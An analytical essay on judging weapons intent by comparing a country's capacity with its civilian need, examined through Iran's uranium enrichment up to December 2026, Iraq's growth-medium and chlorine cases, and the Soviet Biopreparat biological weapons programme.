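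By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On Iran Watch's assumptions, 33.4 kg of this would yield enough material for one weapon after further enrichment, so the stock was enough for 13 weapons. In February 2025 nearly all of Iran's uranium at this level was still uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, and only about 2 kg had been converted to any other form. If Iran had been making fuel or isotope targets from it, much more should have been converted.

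Iran's programme as a whole was turning uranium with a plausible civilian use into 60% uranium, which had none. Iran said its main aim was to accumulate uranium at 4 to 5% for power-reactor fuel, but Albright and colleagues also noted that it had used that stock extensively as feed for the 60% line. In December 2024 Fordow switched to 20% feed, which raised its output of 60% uranium almost sevenfold. Iran was then consuming 20% uranium about nine times as fast as it produced it.

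For uranium enriched to 20%, Iran itself declared the need and admitted to a surplus. In 2011 the head of its atomic energy organisation said that the Tehran reactor needed 1.5 kg a month and that Iran could make 5 kg, and later confirmed that the country had more than the reactor required.

### Iran's reasons

Iran's best argument for enriching its own uranium is that foreign supply has been unreliable. In 1974 it lent $1.18 billion towards the Eurodif plant and acquired a 10% share, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. The revolutionary government cancelled its agreements with Eurodif in 1979 and stopped paying. When Iran asked for its uranium in 1991, France refused, citing sanctions. Iran also says that foreign suppliers denied it fuel for the Tehran reactor in 2009. The World Nuclear Association gives a less one-sided account, in which Russia and France were to provide fuel in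 exchange for Iranian low-enriched uranium, but the parties disagreed over how much Iran would hand over at once. Any government with this history would probably want an alternative supplier.

However, enriching uranium at home would have secured only one step of the fuel supply. Iran would still have needed Russian cooperation to make the assemblies, and producing 19 tonnes of 4% fuel a year at 0.3% tails requires about 170 tonnes of natural uranium. Iran's mine at Gachin produced about 21 tonnes a year. In 2017, officials expected 40 tonnes a year from Saghand and were trying to buy 950 tonnes from Kazakhstan. An embargo that stopped Russian fuel might well have stopped Kazakh uranium too. The supply argument explains why Iran wanted to learn enrichment, but it does little to explain why it enriched to 60%.

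Iran also points to reactors it plans to build, an ambition that goes back to the Shah. A second Russian unit has been under construction at Bushehr since 2019, and Iran has announced a smaller reactor of its own design at Darkhovin and four large ones on the Hormuz coast. If it built them all, 58,800 SWU would be small compared with the enrichment they needed. But Russia has promised the fuel for the Russian units, and most of the other projects have barely progressed. Iran has also withheld evidence that would support its claim, which it would have good reason to provide if it wanted inspectors to count future reactors as part of its need. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under which states declare their ten-year plans, and stopped giving the IAEA the early design information for new plants that its safeguards arrangements require.

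Iran's third reply is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so the size of Natanz did not in itself breach the treaty. But a right to enrich doesn't show that Iran needs the capacity. The right also depends on peaceful purpose and compliance with safeguards. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities, and separate Security Council resolutions had ordered it to suspend enrichment.

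Iran may also have built up its stock of 60% enriched uranium as leverage in negotiations. That would explain why it broke the limits in steps after the American withdrawal and left the uranium where inspectors could weigh it. A government rushing to build a bomb would be unlikely to do that. But the stock is valuable as leverage only because it could become a bomb, and a government that wanted to keep the option of building one would accumulate the same stock in the same way. Leverage isn't a civilian need either, so anyone who offers this explanation accepts that Iran had more 60% uranium than its civilian programme needed.

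### What US intelligence concluded about a decision

The IAEA found that Iran had a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003, as summarised in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025). The programme aimed to build five warheads and included computer models of implosion, tests with high explosives and work to fit a new payload to the Shahab-3 missile.

In December 2007 US intelligence agencies publicly judged, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They had moderate confidence that it had not restarted by the middle of 2007, and thought that Iran was at a minimum keeping the option open. Their public assessment in 2025 similarly stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003.

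If these judgements are right, capacity and intent moved in opposite directions. Iran was working on a weapon when it had almost no centrifuges. Its pilot plant at Natanz started only in 2003, and by 2006 a single cascade of 164 machines had produced low-enriched uranium. By May 2014 the centrifuges in operation could perform about 7,100 SWU a year, and by 2025 the figure was several times higher, yet Iran was not known to have decided to build a bomb. An analyst who inferred intent from the size of the plant would have underestimated it in 2002 and overestimated it in 2025. Capacity and intent were still related, because the early weapons programme probably shaped what Iran built later, especially Fordow.

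The judgements may be wrong, and they became less reassuring over time. Until 2024 US agencies regularly stated that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device, but they then dropped that wording. Albright and colleagues went further and asserted in March 2025 that weapons work was steadily progressing out of inspectors' sight. The IAEA's assessment of May 2025 supports a middle position. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency presented clear evidence of past safeguards violations but found none of a current illicit programme. In March 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had never had information about a structured, systematic programme to build a weapon. He was presumably speaking of recent years, given the agency's findings about the period before 2004.

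### From the June 2025 strikes to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which the IAEA planned to inspect on 13 June. Israel began its attacks that day and continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security, which publishes Albright's analyses, estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the arrangement in November.

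The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva. A ceasefire paused the fighting on 8 April. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the same in April.

In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It had recently inspected Bushehr but none of the enrichment plants. It also could not count Iran's centrifuges, because it had had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them. Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had secretly made 10% more advanced centrifuges than it installed over those years, it would have about 1,300 in reserve. On Iran Watch's output assumptions, these could perform about 6,100 SWU a year.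 That is 6% of what Bushehr needs, but starting from uranium enriched to 60%, it could in theory produce enough material for a bomb in under ten days. With the stock unaccounted for, the capacity that would matter for a weapon is now far too small to look like a surplus over civilian need.

When the IAEA reported again on 13 November 2026, it singled out the new plant. Inspectors still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan. Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably stored there.

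Negotiators have meanwhile returned to the questions of 2014 and added the stockpile. By June 2026 the talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement, but they missed the 17 August deadline.

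In October the US vice president, JD Vance, asked why a country that didn't want a nuclear weapon would need uranium enriched to 60%. He also called for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity, which left it unclear whether Washington still demanded zero enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). The question about 60% is the stronger point because it doesn't depend on how many reactors Iran may one day build.

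Iran has not given way on the stockpile. In November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Ten days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the talks as stuck on that issue. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said in an interview quoted on 6 December that Iran had never left the negotiating table and was also ready for another war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He wanted Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks about them.

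## Iraq: a correct inference from growth medium and a wrong one from chlorine

In April 1995 United Nations inspectors inferred from an enormous import of growth medium that Iraq had probably made biological weapons. Iraq admitted it within months. In October 2002 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) inferred from an apparent surplus of chlorine that Iraq was diverting some of it to banned work such as making chemical weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no sign of such diversion. Iraq had lied to inspectors before both inferences, so its dishonesty can't explain why only the first was right.

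### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

The inspectors of 1995 worked for the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had set up after the 1991 Gulf War to disarm Iraq. Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg of growth medium a year. At that rate, the 39 tonnes it imported in 1988 would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Hospitals could have used at most about 1 tonne in that time, leaving some 38 tonnes to expire. The mismatch was actually larger, because the 200 kg covered every type of medium that hospitals used and the import consisted of only a few.

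Iraq explained the order as a one-off mistake in quantity and packaging. Diagnostic tests use very little growth medium, and it deteriorates quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell it to hospitals in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. A single 100 kg drum would have supplied every hospital in the country for six months. The import also lacked the types that hospitals used most. The types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq admitted studying in a military laboratory.

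The inspectors also had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and they found further supplies in large packages. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a one-off mistake. The health ministry kept placing its usual small orders through its own import division. It bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, officially part of the trade ministry, had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two. UNMOVIC, the inspection body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, later cited a 1986 directive in its *Compendium*, a history of Iraq's biological weapons programme. The directive made the trade ministry division "the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, which took over the biological weapons programme in 1987.

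Iraq could show the inspectors only about 22 tonnes of the growth medium. It said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also had not replaced the hospitals' lost supplies, although it had plenty of the medium in good condition. Iraq presented delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

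This evidence ruled out the hospital explanation, but it didn't prove that Iraq had made weapons. A vaccine factory might also buy medium in large drums, so the packaging would have been much less incriminating if Iraq had named one as the customer. The inspectors therefore also relied on Iraq's other procurement efforts. According to the United Nations report of April 1995, the same import division had tried to order anthrax strains known to suit biological warfare. Iraq denied this, but the potential supplier confirmed it. The division had also procured a spray dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, which spread well when used as a weapon. Iraq said the dryer was for biological pesticide, which doesn't need such fine particles.

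### Al Hakam, the animal-feed factory

Iraq said its largest suspect site, Al Hakam, was for making single-cell protein, which is food or animal feed made from microbes. A factory grows yeast or another microbe on a cheap source of carbon, such as methanol, ethanol or brewery waste, then collects and dries the cells. The powder made at Al Hakam was 39% to 46% protein. A feed factory was a sensible cover story because the work requires fermenters, separators and dryers, which can also produce bacteria for weapons.

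Several features of Al Hakam made no sense for a plant making animal feed. Its designers had specified filters fine enough to trap microbes for the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq said these would stop animal diseases from spreading, but a building used only for feeding trials wouldn't need them. A supplier told the inspectors that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories. Iraq denied it and said the relevant page of the building plans was lost.

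Iraq had also built the plant in great secrecy. It could not produce any public announcement of what it now called one of the world's largest single-cell protein projects, and no foreign contractor had ever visited the site. Iraq had also lied about the destination of one of the fermenters by naming a different site on the end-user certificate, which is given to the exporting country. UNMOVIC added that the buildings stood in three separate areas of a 3 by 6 km site, and that the military industry commission oversaw the plant instead of the agriculture ministry. In May 1995 the plant held more than 400 kg of a growth medium that was inconsistent with making single-cell protein.

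The plant's capacity was far below the civilian need that Iraq declared. Its director, Rihab Taha, put Iraq's need for single-cell protein at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. The largest fermenter planned for the site would have made about 500 tonnes. Actual output between 1992 and 1994 was about 20 tonnes, or roughly a ten-thousandth of one year's need, and nearly all of it was dried brewery waste. UNMOVIC found the project suspicious partly because of this shortfall, since Iraq had no definite plans to expand beyond the one large fermenter and could offer no commercial case for it. If a cover story claims an almost unlimited need, a plant of any size can pass a comparison of capacity with need, but the owner may be unable to explain why the plant is so small.

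Inspectors disagreed about Al Hakam. A team that visited in September and October 1991 suspected that Iraq had planned it as the next stage of a weapons programme. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007) summarises the former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan's account of another team's visit in April 1994. That team's internal report concluded that nobody could use the site to produce biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the barriers that keep dangerous microbes away from staff and surroundings. The report infuriated some members of the team.

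The 1994 team correctly found that containment was missing but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Iraq had ordered filtered ventilation for the laboratories and the animal house, but the equipment never arrived after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Staff had meanwhile been growing anthrax and producing botulinum toxin in a shed with ordinary ventilators. The team had assumed that a weapons programme would follow the safety standards of a well-run laboratory. The 1995 report came closer to the truth because it assessed the purpose of the original design, including equipment Iraq had ordered but never received.

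### What Iraq admitted

On 1 July 1995 Iraq told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. On 4 August it handed over a written declaration along the same lines. UNSCOM's experts had seen a draft and strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the 17 tonnes of missing growth medium.

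Four days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq had made its first admission five weeks before the defection, which is sometimes credited with exposing the programme. The growth medium was probably one reason for that first admission. Another was that Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions and had offered to deal with the biological question if the prospects for lifting them looked good.

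According to the chronology that Iraq then supplied, given in the United Nations report of October 1995, officials decided on full-scale production towards the end of 1987. They chose the Al Hakam site in March 1988, the year of the large import of growth medium. The inspectors had therefore correctly inferred a weapons decision from the medium, and the date of that decision was consistent with the date of the import.

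Even so, inspectors couldn't tell from the medium how much agent Iraq had made. Iraq eventually declared about 13,600 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,400 litres of concentrated anthrax. UNMOVIC calculated that the available fermenters could have made 21,000 to 28,000 litres of the toxin and 11,700 litres of anthrax, but it could not confirm that they had. Its estimates from the missing medium were also only theoretical limits.

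The medium also did not show what Iraq was doing in 1995. Iraq said it had destroyed its agents and weapons in the summer of 1991, and neither UNMOVIC nor the investigators who searched the country after 2003 found anything to contradict this. The programme UNSCOM had inferred was already over, though Al Hakam still had the equipment and staff to start another. UNSCOM ordered work there to stop in December 1995, and Iraq destroyed the plant under UN supervision in mid-1996.

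### The chlorine argument

When the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), there had been no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years. The paper asserted that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of them. Part of the case concerned a chemical plant called Fallujah II, which made chlorine and phenol. Both have ordinary uses but are also raw materials for the precursors of blister and nerve agents.

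Iraq had three other chlorine plants with much higher capacity for civilian production, and the CIA judged that these plants and imports together more than met the need for water treatment. Since 1997, Iraq had imported 15 million kg of chlorine under the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let it sell oil to buy civilian goods. It had used 10 million kg and had 5 million in stock. The CIA took this as "suggesting that some domestically produced chlorine has been diverted" to banned activities such as making chemical agents.

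The second step is weaker than it looks, because the surplus that the CIA could count was imported chlorine still in storage, which nobody had diverted. The suspicion was about chlorine made in Iraq, for which the paper gave no production figure. The CIA seems to have reasoned that if Iraq had imported chlorine to spare, it could not have needed its own for water and must have used it for something else. But chlorine has other uses in the chemical industry, such as making PVC plastic, and the CIA had counted only water treatment as civilian need.

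The paper treated vaccines similarly. It described the new storage space at a serum and vaccine institute as far beyond legitimate medical needs, and it objected to the renovation of a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, arguing that Iraq could easily import all the vaccine it needed through the UN. By that reasoning, any domestic plant is surplus if its product can be imported. Iraq had used the foot-and-mouth plant to make biological agents before 1991, so suspicion was reasonable, but that history was much better evidence than the supposed lack of need. After 2003, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had restarted biological weapons work.

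### What the Fallujah works was doing

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, found no production units configured to make chemical agents or their key precursors. It also found that Iraq had been short of chlorine, which had held up PVC production at one plant and hurt the wider economy. Like many of Iraq's chemical works, its chlorine plants were running at less than half capacity because of old equipment and poor maintenance. Those that still made chlorine had corroded condensers and could produce it only in water, so Iraq had to import the pure gas from China. The CIA had therefore overestimated how much chlorine Iraq's plants could produce and underestimated how much its civilian economy needed.

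Fallujah II belonged to the Tariq Company. An annex on the company, published alongside the Iraq Survey Group's *The Iraqi Industrial Committee*, describes a site in poor condition. It made chlorine from 1993 to 1996 and only sporadically afterwards. An Indian firm began repairs in 1999 and had the chlorine plant running again by March 2000, but one of the membranes that separated the chlorine was second-hand and tore easily. Production stopped again months before the war. The phenol plant had lacked working temperature controls for years, and a large resin factory that should have been a natural customer was importing phenol from South Africa instead.

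The plant's director said the chlorine had gone to local sanitation plants or into water-purifying compounds that the company made on site and sold. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the Iraq Survey Group also inspected the site, interviewed other staff and searched company documents, and found no indication that chlorine had gone to a weapons programme. His account is more believable because the state of the equipment kept the works from supplying even its local market.

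Several of the CIA's other observations about the works were correct. The works had made precursors for mustard and nerve agents before 1991, and many of its senior staff, including the head of the chlorine factory, came from Iraq's old chemical weapons establishment. Documents also showed that the company had set up a committee, with a member from Iraqi intelligence, to conceal imports connected with the Indian firm's repairs. Similar secrecy had been one of the better clues to a weapons programme at Al Hakam, but Iraq had a reason to hide its purchases for Fallujah even if the chlorine was for drinking water, because it was under sanctions and had to report imports of dual-use goods.

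The Iraq Survey Group judged that the Iraqi government had long intended to restart chemical weapons production once sanctions ended. Iraq had the sulphur, chlorine and ethylene to make large quantities of mustard agent. Production could have begun within days if the ingredients were already together at a suitable plant, and otherwise within weeks. Iraq could not have made nerve agents without importing phosphorus compounds. The CIA's warning that Iraq could quickly convert civilian chemical plants to weapons production was therefore partly right, but the agency mistook signs of that ability for signs that production had begun.

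### The size of missile buildings

In its paper, the CIA also inferred intent from the size of missile facilities. Security Council resolution 687 allowed Iraq to keep ballistic missiles with ranges up to 150 km. At Al-Rafah, where Iraq tested liquid-fuelled engines by firing them in a fixed stand, it was building a new stand. The new stand was larger than both the one for the short-range al-Samoud missile and an old one for Scuds, which could fly 300 km. The CIA called tests of engines for banned missiles the "only plausible explanation".

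At al-Mutasim, Iraq assembled and tested solid-fuel motors for the Ababil-100, another short-range missile. The site had earlier been part of the project to build the Badr-2000, a missile with a planned range of 750 to 1,000 km. The CIA thought some of the new buildings were large enough to suggest that Iraq was preparing to develop banned systems again. It drew the same conclusion about a third site, al-Mamoun, where Iraq had rebuilt two halls for mixing solid fuel at about their original Badr-2000 size.

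Later findings partly supported these inferences. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that a test stand nearing completion could handle engines more powerful than the al-Samoud's, but that inspectors had not linked it to any banned activity. After the war, investigators found Iraqi designs for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had gone into production. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to concentrate on ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons after sanctions ended. The CIA was broadly right that Iraq wanted longer-range missiles. These findings give weaker support to its reading of any particular building, since a government that wants such missiles may still build a large hall for another reason.

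Size was probably a better clue for missiles than for chlorine because the permitted need was easier to define. The resolution set a maximum range, and engineers can estimate how powerful an engine a missile of that range requires. A test stand built for much larger engines exceeds that need whatever the state of the economy. The CIA still went too far in calling its explanation the only plausible one, because engineers sometimes build test equipment with spare capacity.

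### Why the growth medium was better evidence

Relative to civilian need, the surplus of growth medium was far larger than the surplus of chlorine. The chlorine in stock equalled half of what Iraq had used since 1997, or about two and a half years' supply at that rate. If civilian demand had been 50% higher than actual use, it would have absorbed the whole stock. Underestimating demand by that much would not be surprising in a country with broken plants and unmet orders for chlorine. The same error in the estimate of hospital need would have barely changed the surplus of growth medium.

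UNSCOM and the CIA also based their estimates of need on different sources. UNSCOM used Iraq's own figure for hospital consumption of growth medium. Iraq had a strong incentive to exaggerate this figure, yet still claimed no more than 200 kg a year. The CIA estimated Iraq's civilian chlorine needs itself, at a time when nobody could visit the plants. An independent estimate is normally safer than a suspect's declaration, but only if the estimator knows the economy. In this case, Iraq's declaration was stronger evidence than the CIA's estimate because it was an admission against Iraq's interest.

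Inspectors could also check features of the growth medium other than its quantity against the official story. They could open a store, read the labels and see that the drums were the wrong size for a hospital and held the wrong types of medium. Chlorine offers much less to check, because the same gas can disinfect water or go into mustard agent. Examining the chlorine itself therefore could not have corrected the CIA's misjudgment of the quantity.

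The chlorine surplus by itself probably had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A damaged country buying chlorine through a slow, UN-supervised import scheme might well have built up a reserve whether or not it was making weapons. Most of the CIA's confidence must have come from what it already believed about Iraq, partly because of the events of 1995. The 2002 paper noted that Iraq had admitted producing biological weapons only after inspectors confronted it with the growth medium and Hussein Kamel defected. That history gave analysts good reason to distrust Iraq, but it was not evidence of how much chlorine the country needed.

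## Biopreparat: weapons capacity hidden inside a large civilian industry

Iraq's growth medium stood out because Iraqi hospitals needed so little of it. The Soviet Union ran a far larger biological weapons programme than Iraq's until about 1992, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Foreign governments could not have found it by comparing national capacity with civilian need. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, a research and production organisation officially part of the civilian microbiological industry. That industry used microbes to make animal feed, antibiotics, vitamins and vaccines on a scale no weapons programme approached.

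### A civilian agency with a military budget

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that military leaders reportedly considered ending it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits two men with reviving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, argued that genetic engineering would lead to better weapons. He won over Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme. Several scientists in the new programme thought that Ovchinnikov mainly wanted influence and money for Soviet biology. He reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

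A secret edict of 1971 ordered new military work and the creation of Biopreparat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, set up Biopreparat in 1973 and transferred existing plants to it in 1974. Another edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so the government was at the same time expanding the weapons programme and the industry that hid it. The government had decided to expand the programme before it signed the convention, but the convention gave it a strong reason to move work out of openly military institutes.

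Biopreparat formally answered to the civilian agency that ran the microbiological industry. But according to Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999), in *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, the Ministry of Defence funded it, the ministry's 15th Directorate supervised it and a lieutenant general ran it.

Estimates of Biopreparat's size vary, partly because they count different things. Bozheyeva and colleagues count about 40 research and production sites. Rimmington (2021), in *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, puts the staff at 30,000 to 40,000 and counts five major military research institutes and five dual-use production plants, plus numerous design and pilot facilities. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives just under 40 sites, with roughly 30,000 staff in the weapons programme. She puts the whole Soviet programme,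 including the military's own institutes, at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. The highest estimates for Biopreparat alone are 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, though some of those sites were workshops and garages.

It is also unclear how much of the work was civilian. By the lowest estimate, civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes an organisation that carried out most Soviet biotechnological production by the 1980s, with its staff split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Some of those cures would have protected Soviet troops, so an even split doesn't mean half the work was peaceful. But Biopreparat did supply the country with vaccines and medicines.

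### Peacetime factories with a wartime purpose

Mobilisation capacity is civilian plant designed to switch to weapons production in a crisis or war. The Soviet government began building it into microbiological factories well before the treaty. Work on the Berdsk Chemical Factory, near Novosibirsk in Siberia, began in 1957, and a decree of August 1958 led to another factory at Omutninsk, in the Kirov region. Both passed to Biopreparat in 1974. The arrangement worked as follows:

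1. In peacetime, the factory made ordinary civilian products.
2. Specialists kept its military sections ready, and staff held periodic tests to check that production could start at short notice.
3. Research institutes elsewhere kept small quantities of the microbes chosen for weapons.
4. On the order to mobilise, the institutes would supply designated factories, which would stop their civilian work and make weapons agents.

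In the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), US intelligence agencies estimated that a factory could probably switch to weapons production in days to weeks. The Soviet Union therefore did not need to store large amounts of agent for long periods.

This arrangement removes most of the evidence an outsider would look for. The same capacity serves the civilian economy in peacetime and the armed forces in war, so the weapons programme needs no extra capacity, and the premise that such a programme would often produce an excess fails. The factory also holds no large quantity of a dangerous microbe until mobilisation, so inspectors applying the treaty's test of quantity there would find nothing to object to. The laboratories that developed the agents were breaching the treaty, but a visitor to the factory would not learn that.

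Although the Soviet Union relied partly on mobilisation, Smithson reports that some sites made agents continuously and kept filled weapons on standby, with an annual output that included about 20 tonnes of smallpox agent. Much of this account comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat official who later took the name Ken Alibek. The CIA and the US Department of Defense thought Alibek exaggerated how much the country made or could make in a year.

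### Stepnogorsk

The best-documented plant in the Biopreparat system was in northern Kazakhstan, 14 km from the town of Stepnogorsk. Construction began in 1982 behind Progress, a civilian biotechnology factory that supplied heat, electricity, specialists and a cover story. It was one of six weapons plants that Biopreparat kept mothballed for the "special time", the Soviet planners' term for mobilisation for total war. *Biohazard*, by Alibek, who was director at Stepnogorsk from the end of 1983, includes a map that marks sites of this kind as reserve mobilisation facilities, to be activated in wartime.

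Western experts estimated that the plant, once mobilised, could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"* points out that full production never took place, so it is a mistake to quote this capacity as a stockpile. The staff of about 800 spent the 1980s developing and testing weapons agents, and also made vaccines, herbicides and medicines on an experimental scale.

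No country has a peaceful use for even one tonne of anthrax agent, so the plant's entire wartime capacity was surplus to civilian need. An outsider who knew only the plant's size could not have recognised this, because the factory could have made many other things. In 1989 the authorities decided to convert some of its lines to human insulin, but the Soviet Union broke up before they could carry out the plan.

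### A million tonnes of feed protein

The Soviet Union had the world's largest industry for single-cell protein, the microbial animal feed that Iraq later claimed to be making at Al Hakam. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) put the industry's output at more than a million tonnes a year. The industry grew out of wartime hunger in besieged Leningrad, where people ate protein grown on wood shavings. By the 1980s it made economic sense, because each tonne of microbial protein replaced about six tonnes of feed grain that the country would otherwise have had to import with foreign currency.

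At the estimated rate, Stepnogorsk could have made 360 tonnes of agent in a full year, which is less than 0.04% of the feed industry's million tonnes. Ten such plants would have made about 0.4%. The comparison is crude because a tonne of weapons agent and a tonne of cattle feed don't require the same production capacity. But even if agent needed a hundred times as much capacity per tonne, Stepnogorsk would have been equivalent to only 3.6% of the feed industry, and feed was only one of the wider industry's products. Foreign estimates of Soviet industrial capacity were probably not accurate enough to reveal a discrepancy of that size.

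The civilian need was just as hard to determine. A country that imports grain can nearly always use more feed, so almost any number of fermenters could have had a peaceful justification. Official production figures were little help, since Soviet managers routinely falsified them to meet the targets of the five-year plans. An analyst who found a factory reporting less than it could make would have had an obvious innocent explanation, and one who found no national surplus would have learned almost nothing about whether a weapons programme existed.

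### What Western intelligence saw and missed

Early American analysts relied heavily on analogy because they lacked better evidence. According to *Enigma of Soviet BW*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, they presumed that the large American programme and Moscow's knowledge of Japan's wartime work had probably led the Soviet Union to build a comparable one.

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons and kept some capability mainly for retaliation. Smithson considers this badly mistaken, citing Soviet plans to attack Western cities with plague and smallpox. But the most detailed of those plans date from the 1980s, and evidence of stagnation in the late 1960s suggests the CIA may have been partly right at the time. Its judgement became badly wrong within a few years, after the 1971 edict.

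By then, Western governments were watching less closely for biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, and after the treaty Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved or retired their specialists. Officials focused on nuclear missiles and tended to regard other weapons as minor. As late as 1979, a senior British official dismissed the biological threat as too vague to worry about.

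In April of that year, anthrax killed about 70 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American analysts correctly traced the outbreak to an accident at a military facility in the city, as the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records. The accident was much stronger evidence than any estimate of capacity, because contaminated meat doesn't normally cause an outbreak of anthrax in the lungs. But it was evidence about only one military site, and not about Berdsk or Omutninsk.

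By 1985, several years before the first senior defector arrived, US agencies had a fairly good description of the mobilisation system, though they did not understand its scale. Their memorandum described seed cultures in scattered research institutes and "predesignated and specially equipped" factories that normally made civilian goods. They noted that such a programme could confine itself to research that might pass as defensive and still produce enough agent for weapons within months of starting production. They did not think that agents from the new genetic work were yet available in large quantities.

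The Defense Intelligence Agency came closer to a surplus argument in its public booklet a year later. It asserted that the "size and scope" of Soviet efforts exceeded any reasonable standard for peaceful or protective work. The conclusion was correct, but the agency gave no figures for capacity or need, and its most detailed evidence was the Sverdlovsk accident. It also placed large-scale weapons production at Ministry of Defence sites and described the civilian industry as a supplier of legitimate products. An argument from size is more plausible for military sites, which don't have to produce animal feed and need only enough capacity for defensive research.

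*Under the Microscope*, a Stanford thesis based on declassified American documents, attributes the underestimate mainly to the ambiguity of dual-use research, and treats complacency and the subject's low priority as results of that ambiguity. This seems only partly right, because the American renunciation and the new treaty were independent reasons for complacency. Ambiguity and complacency probably reinforced each other, since ambiguous evidence takes more analysts to interpret and governments were employing fewer of them.

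Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the account. The programme's full scale became known only through these two defections, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

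### Size and design inside the buildings

Pasechnik's information led a British and American team to make the first foreign visit to Biopreparat, in secret, in January 1991. At the four sites they toured, their hosts denied any weapons work. Staff had stripped laboratories of equipment and sterilised the production tanks. In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to reciprocal visits to non-military biological sites, known as the trilateral visits, but these did not give access to the Russian military's own institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, as calling the resulting situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

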